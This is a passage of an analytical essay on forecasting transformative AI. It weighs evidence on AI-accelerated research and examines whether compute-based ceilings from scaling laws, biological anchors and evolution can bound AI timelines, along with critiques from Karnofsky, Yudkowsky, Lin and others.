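By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of it. Yet on 29 November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both could be true if AI's help mostly makes up for ideas getting harder to find.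 However, an interview is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, and Google has an interest in how fast its progress looks. The pace of innovation may also differ between companies, in which case an industry-wide trend will describe none of them well.

The AI Futures Project treated METR's estimate as its most important new evidence. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had found that measured progress was at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of rapid AI development, and by July they had raised this figure to about 75%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's figures that using AI makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario.

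All the forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster, had previously given such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

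Several of their methods still assume a steady pace, but a faster one. Extending the recent rate of progress without further acceleration gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extending an exponential trend in self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. Their full model, in which automation speeds up research, gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration. The median is later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, because fewer of the explosive runs fit.

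That full model doesn't assume a constant pace, and its developers had updated it less than three months before. Even so, with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. They haven't settled on an explanation for the miss.

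## Whether a new method can only lower the compute requirement

Trends in the pace of innovation can break, as the trend in time horizons did around when reasoning models arrived. A compute requirement may look more robust, because there is a simple argument that a new method can only lower it. Suppose a transformer trained with $10^{31}$ FLOP would be transformative. If someone invents a new architecture next year, developers will still know how to train transformers, so $10^{31}$ FLOP will still be enough. They will switch only if the new architecture is better. The requirement is therefore $10^{31}$ FLOP or less.

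In symbols, if $C_{\text{old}}$ is the compute that TAI needs with today's methods and $C_{\text{new}}$ is what it needs with a future one, then

$$C_{\text{TAI}} = \min(C_{\text{old}},\, C_{\text{new}}) \le C_{\text{old}}$$

If today's methods can produce TAI with compute $C_{\text{old}}$, a new method can't raise the requirement above that amount, whatever compute $C_{\text{new}}$ it needs. This makes the argument attractive to forecasters who can't predict the next paradigm. But today's methods might be unable to produce TAI with any amount of compute. $C_{\text{old}}$ would then be infinite and would put no upper limit on the requirement.

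### Ceilings from scaling laws and from brains

Barnett and Besiroglu present the Direct Approach as a way to find an upper bound on the compute requirement, since copying human experts would be enough for transformative AI even if developers take another route. In 2023, Barnett put a reasonable hard upper bound at about $10^{40}$ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and his central estimate between $10^{30}$ and $10^{35}$. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Sempere, 2023) describes the result as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional mainly on the scaling laws continuing as they have so far.

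Cotra made a similar argument for brain-based estimates in her 2020 report. She wrote that by the time developers can afford one route to TAI, somebody will plausibly have taken that route or a cheaper one, even if the cheaper one has nothing to do with modern machine learning.

Karnofsky gives the fullest defence in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the criticisms of Cotra's model. The model treats TAI as the product of brute-force trial and error on long tasks, and he thinks developers almost certainly won't build it that way. He expects narrow systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually become broader. But on Cotra's figures, by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take an enormous amount of computation to attempt even once. They would also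 have had about 40 years to solve the other problems. He would therefore be "mildly surprised" if TAI hadn't arrived by then.

From this, Karnofsky estimates at least a 10% chance of TAI by 2036, a 50% chance by 2060 and a two-thirds chance by 2100. He would usually translate mild surprise as 60–65%, but he lowers the 2060 figure to 50% because he thinks the claim carries a burden of proof.

Karnofsky also has little sympathy for the view that TAI by 2036 is more than 50% likely. An upper bound on the compute requirement can't support his position, because the true requirement could be far lower. He needs other premises, such as his claim that he saw no particular reason to expect a completely different paradigm within 15 years. Even that may not be enough, because existing methods could also produce TAI with far less compute than Cotra's figures suggest.

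An upper bound on the compute requirement can easily end up being used as a central estimate. Cotra openly used hers this way because she thought other sources of error pushed in the opposite direction. A commenter on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* suspected Barnett of doing the same, and Barnett replied that his own estimate was lower than the model's. According to the forum post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, the timeline views behind Open Philanthropy's funding centred on Cotra's median.

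### How the old method could fail at any scale

One way is to run out of text. In the earlier example, a model has to bring its reducible loss down to 0.0167 to write a convincing scientific paper. Even an infinitely large model would still have the penalty for finite data, $B/D^{\beta}$. With the coefficients that Hoffmann and colleagues published, that penalty alone exceeds 0.0167 unless the model sees at least

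$$D = \left(\frac{410.7}{0.0167}\right)^{1/0.28} \approx 4.8 \times 10^{15} \text{ tokens}$$

which is about 320 times as much as a training set of 15 trillion tokens. If developers can't find that much fresh text, no amount of compute will reach the target. The corrected coefficients are much more forgiving. They put the minimum at about 84 trillion tokens, though a model of practical size would need several times more. (Developers can also repeat text or have models write more of it, but the scaling law covers neither.)

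The floor of the loss may be a bigger problem. The Direct Approach treats $E$ as the randomness of the text itself, but experiments only measure the lowest loss that transformers seem to approach. Suppose this is higher than the true randomness by an amount $\delta$. The divergence between the model and human writers is then $(L - E) + \delta$ per token, and more training can't remove $\delta$. At 90% confidence, the longest text that could pass for an expert's is

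$$k_{\max} \approx \frac{1.758\, s}{\delta}$$

where $s$ is the judge's slowdown. For a 5,600-token paper and the median slowdown of 53.1, $\delta$ has to be below 0.0167, which is less than 1% of the corrected floor of 1.82. If $\delta$ is 0.01, the compute requirement rises about 380-fold. If it is 0.02, the ceiling disappears. Barnett has acknowledged that real models probably wouldn't converge on the true randomness of English, partly because they can only look back over a limited passage. Nobody knows how large $\delta$ is. A new architecture could have a smaller one, and then it could do something that the transformer could never do at any scale.

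A model with low loss might also lack the right skills. Commenters pointed out to Barnett that scientists learn by running experiments as well as by reading, and that a model could lower its average loss by getting better at text unrelated to science. He replied that the method mainly predicts when models will reason reliably over long passages, and that it was questionable to assume TAI would follow.

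Computer chess shows both how the ceiling argument works and how it can fail. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) quotes Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra on her report, as saying that a modern program could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about 50 times less compute than the actual winner used. The winner's compute was therefore a valid ceiling for that level of play, though about 50 times more than a modern program needed. But Christiano also says that one basically can't scale the old programs up to the 2015 level of play. An estimate based on 1995 software would therefore have given no ceiling on the compute needed to reach that level.

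### Whether evolution gives a safer ceiling

The evolution anchor seems to avoid these problems, because evolution did produce intelligence. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects objections to Cotra's figure and estimates how much each would change it.

| What the estimate counts | Ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The activity of all animal brains (Cotra) | $10^{41}$ |
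| The same, plus a simulated world as detailed as Minecraft or a weather model | Still about $10^{41}$ |
| The energy Earth receives, converted at the efficiency of human bodies or brains | $2 \times 10^{40}$ to $6 \times 10^{40}$ |
| The energy Earth receives, converted using the physical limits of computing | $10^{45}$ |
| Brain activity, with an allowance for evolution having been lucky | Up to $10^{47}$ |
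| Every atom in living things and their environment | $10^{60}$ |

The fourth row comes from Ege Erdil. He divides Earth's yearly energy budget, about $4 \times 10^{24}$ joules, by the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. He then lowers the result by about 11 orders of magnitude, because real systems fall far short of that limit and most of the energy doesn't contribute to evolution. This leaves $10^{36}$ FLOP per year for a billion years.

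The fifth row allows for luck because of a selection effect. Intelligent observers can only find themselves on planets where intelligence evolved, so evolution might usually need many more tries than it did on Earth. Erdil estimates this correction at between zero and six orders of magnitude.

Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish the computation evolution performed from the computation people would need to simulate it, which can be far greater. The $10^{60}$ figure is an extreme case, and most of those atoms were surely irrelevant to intelligence. But the range shows that even this upper bound depends on a judgement about which parts of nature matter.

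Jennifer Lin raises a deeper objection in *A review of the bio anchors report* (April 2022). To rerun evolution, researchers would have to choose a set of possible brain designs to search, and compute alone would not solve that problem. A set that was too narrow might leave out every design that works, while the search might never finish if the set was too wide. Brains contain feedback loops and change their wiring over a lifetime, and Ahuja and Schmidt quote Lin as saying that evolution's range of designs is larger than that of 2020 algorithms "in a way that we don't even know how to specify".

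### Better does not always mean less compute

Developers plausibly switch only to better methods, but reducing training compute may not be their main goal. LLaMA-3 is an example that involved no change of architecture. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens, using $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Under the corrected Chinchilla scaling law, a model of about 34 billion parameters could have reached the same loss with $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Meta used about 5.5 times the minimum training compute to get a model a quarter of the size, which takes less compute to run.

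A new architecture could succeed in the same way, by running faster, needing less memory or making better use of chips. If it needed twice as many FLOP but raised the share of a chip's maximum speed that training achieves from 10% to 35%, training would cost 43% less. The first transformative training run could therefore use more compute than the ceiling, even though the ceiling amount would have been enough.

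### From a ceiling on compute to a ceiling on the date

A known compute requirement gives a latest date for transformative AI only if compute keeps growing. A run of $10^{32}$ FLOP is about 200,000 times larger than Grok 4's. If physical compute grows by a factor of 5 a year, developers would reach that size in under eight years. If growth slows to a doubling each year, it would take them almost 18.

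Forecasters usually shorten this wait by assuming that algorithms will improve too. But if researchers abandon the transformer for a new method, they will probably stop improving it. Falling back on the transformer would then take as much compute as it did when they left it, though cheaper hardware would lower the price of that compute. A forecaster therefore can't treat the transformer as a guaranteed fallback and also assume that everyone will keep working on it.

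Developers also need suitable training data and environments, and Karnofsky warns that these may be extremely hard to find for some crucial tasks. He also warns that a model might not learn some tasks even after extensive trial and error. Cotra thought her model gave too high a probability of TAI for 2025, because datasets, testing and regulation would take time even once the compute was affordable. She thought it gave too low a probability for 2075, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different route by then.

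A ceiling on the compute requirement can also be valid but useless. Alexander imagines a Victorian who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that people will too, once they build ships as big as the Moon. The largest ship in 1858 was about 200 metres long, and the Victorian's rough figure for the Moon is 350,000 metres. If ship length doubles every 18 years, ships reach that size in 2052. This ceiling is valid in a way, since people could stand such a ship on its end and climb into space, but the rockets that got there were shorter than the largest ship of 1858.

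Epoch AI's factor of 5/7 is a guess about how far below the ceiling the true requirement lies. Any such guess depends on assumptions about future methods, which the ceiling argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, rejects compute as a useful anchor. He made his case in a fictional dialogue from December 2021 that *Biological Anchors* quotes at length. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that TAI will arrive once a computer can draw 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything. He thinks they will use computation just as differently, and that people notice the problem with watts only because they understand energy better than computation.

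Yudkowsky's historical example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who he says predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, based on the computing speed of the brain. Computers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Readers who went back to Moravec's book objected that he had forecast only the hardware for around 2010 and expected machines to match people decades later. That makes the example much less damaging to compute-based forecasts.

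Yudkowsky also tests Cotra's assumption that better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two or three years. The assumption seems to imply that researchers could match GPT-2 using only pre-transformer techniques and about twice the compute, and reach professional-level Go with 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. He finds both absurd. The curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues support him on GPT-2, since they imply that an LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with $10^{21}$ FLOP. The LSTM's requirement was a very poor estimate of the transformer's, but as far as the curves show, it was still an upper bound.

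He was criticizing Cotra's report, since the Direct Approach didn't exist yet, but his objection applies to both. If the first transformative system is not a large network that learns by gradient descent, its designers may have no use for counts of parameters, tokens or subjective seconds.

In Alexander's account, Karnofsky replied that he would take an estimate in watts seriously if AI systematically improved with more power, if its power use were just approaching the brain's, and if nobody had a better measure. He thought roughly the same conditions held for computation. He also doubted that a new paradigm was likely to be dominant by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and the field may have changed paradigms more often before then because the earlier ones were making less progress.

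Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued that hardware has driven more progress than software, and that new paradigms tend to follow growth in compute. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, replied that software could still change the hardware requirement by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and much less predictably.

Yudkowsky answered the ceiling argument by denying that the old method would work. He suspected that GPT-3's exact architecture, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at a level not much better than he expected from GPT-4. Karnofsky agreed that the exact architecture probably wouldn't be enough, but thought that something fairly close to it would be a strong contender. So far the evidence favours Karnofsky. After GPT-4, the loss of OpenAI's models kept falling, and the models began to resolve open mathematical problems. But developers changed both the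 architecture and the training recipe, and nobody has trained the original design at the size of a brain.

### Would a new paradigm bring TAI forward?

Yudkowsky also expects a new paradigm to bring TAI sooner. He places the training requirement between that of evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and that of childhood, in which an efficient learner learns a lot from limited experience. He expects new paradigms to move AI towards the childhood end. The fictional Open Philanthropy in his dialogue objects that new paradigms could also need more compute, as deep learning needed more than Moravec had imagined.

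Yudkowsky argued that either deep learning would be fast or something better would replace it first. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten judged this "basically on the mark" because deep learning turned out to be fast. That seems fair as a judgement of the timelines. But the existing paradigm kept working and more compute kept helping, so the outcome doesn't support Yudkowsky's claim that forecasters can learn nothing from compute.

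His two cases leave out a third, in which deep learning never reaches TAI and nobody finds a replacement for decades. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Lin thinks TAI will need a more efficient paradigm than deep learning and can imagine the necessary breakthroughs taking much longer than 30 years. But her technical argument covers only simple feed-forward networks, which have no memory, and she told a critic that she hadn't shown that other architectures can't scale.

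A commenter on Lin's post reduced the disagreement to the probability that the brain depends on some special architecture that is outside the range of current algorithms and that people couldn't find by imitating evolution either. The commenter reads Lin as giving this a 50% chance and Cotra as giving it 10%, and considers even 5% generous. Cotra's model gave about an 80% chance of TAI by 2100. Replacing her 10% with 50% lowers that to about 40%, and the median moves past the end of the century unless someone discovers the architecture.

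If current methods would eventually produce TAI on their own, a paradigm shift can only bring it forward. Otherwise, TAI has to wait for a shift, and we can't predict from compute trends how long that will take. Evidence since 2022 has strengthened Cotra's case, as models have progressed from short tasks to ones that take a programmer many hours. Lin's case is strongest for abilities that nobody yet knows how to train.

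### If someone found a child's learning algorithm tomorrow

Suppose someone publishes an algorithm that learns as much from a given amount of experience as a child does, including whatever a child gets from evolution. A person reading continuously for 32 years would read fewer than 5 billion tokens. The worked example needs 41 quadrillion, almost 10 million times as many.

An algorithm that learns from little data could still need a lot of compute, because it might do a lot of computation on each sentence. If it used as much compute per second as the brain, learning would take $10^{24}$ FLOP, the starting figure of Cotra's lifetime anchor. At 500 times that rate, learning would take about as much compute as Grok 4's training run. The table assumes that the algorithm needs no more compute than that run, that the result is transformative, and that the published ceilings were valid to begin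 with.

| Published number | After the discovery |
|---|---|
| $10^{15}$ FLOP per second for the brain | Still true |
| The fitted exponents and the factor of six in $6ND$ | Still true of transformers |
| $2.1 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP as enough to write a convincing paper | True but useless |
| Cotra's $10^{31}$ to $10^{38}$ FLOP for neural networks with 2020 algorithms | True but useless |
| $10^{41}$ FLOP as a ceiling from evolution | True but useless |
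| The thousandfold allowance in the lifetime anchor | False for the new algorithm |
| $3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, the worked example after the 5/7 adjustment | False as an estimate of the requirement |
| Algorithms becoming about three times as efficient each year | True of the past, false for the year of the discovery |
| Median dates that rest on these requirements | Probably too late |

The 5/7 adjustment could not have produced the right answer, because it pulls every requirement towards $10^{25}$ FLOP, so a ceiling above that point always gives an estimate above it. If the discovery brought brain-like efficiency, it would lower the requirement in the worked example by more than seven orders of magnitude in a day, a reduction that would normally take about 15 years at threefold a year.

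Developers would still have to supply the experience. A computer running a hundred times faster than the brain could get through 32 years of learning in about four months, provided that the algorithm can learn from text and simulations. If it had to learn as children do, by talking to people and handling things, the pace of those interactions would limit how fast it learned. The date would then depend on how many copies could learn at once and pool what they learned, which the compute figures in the table don't estimate.
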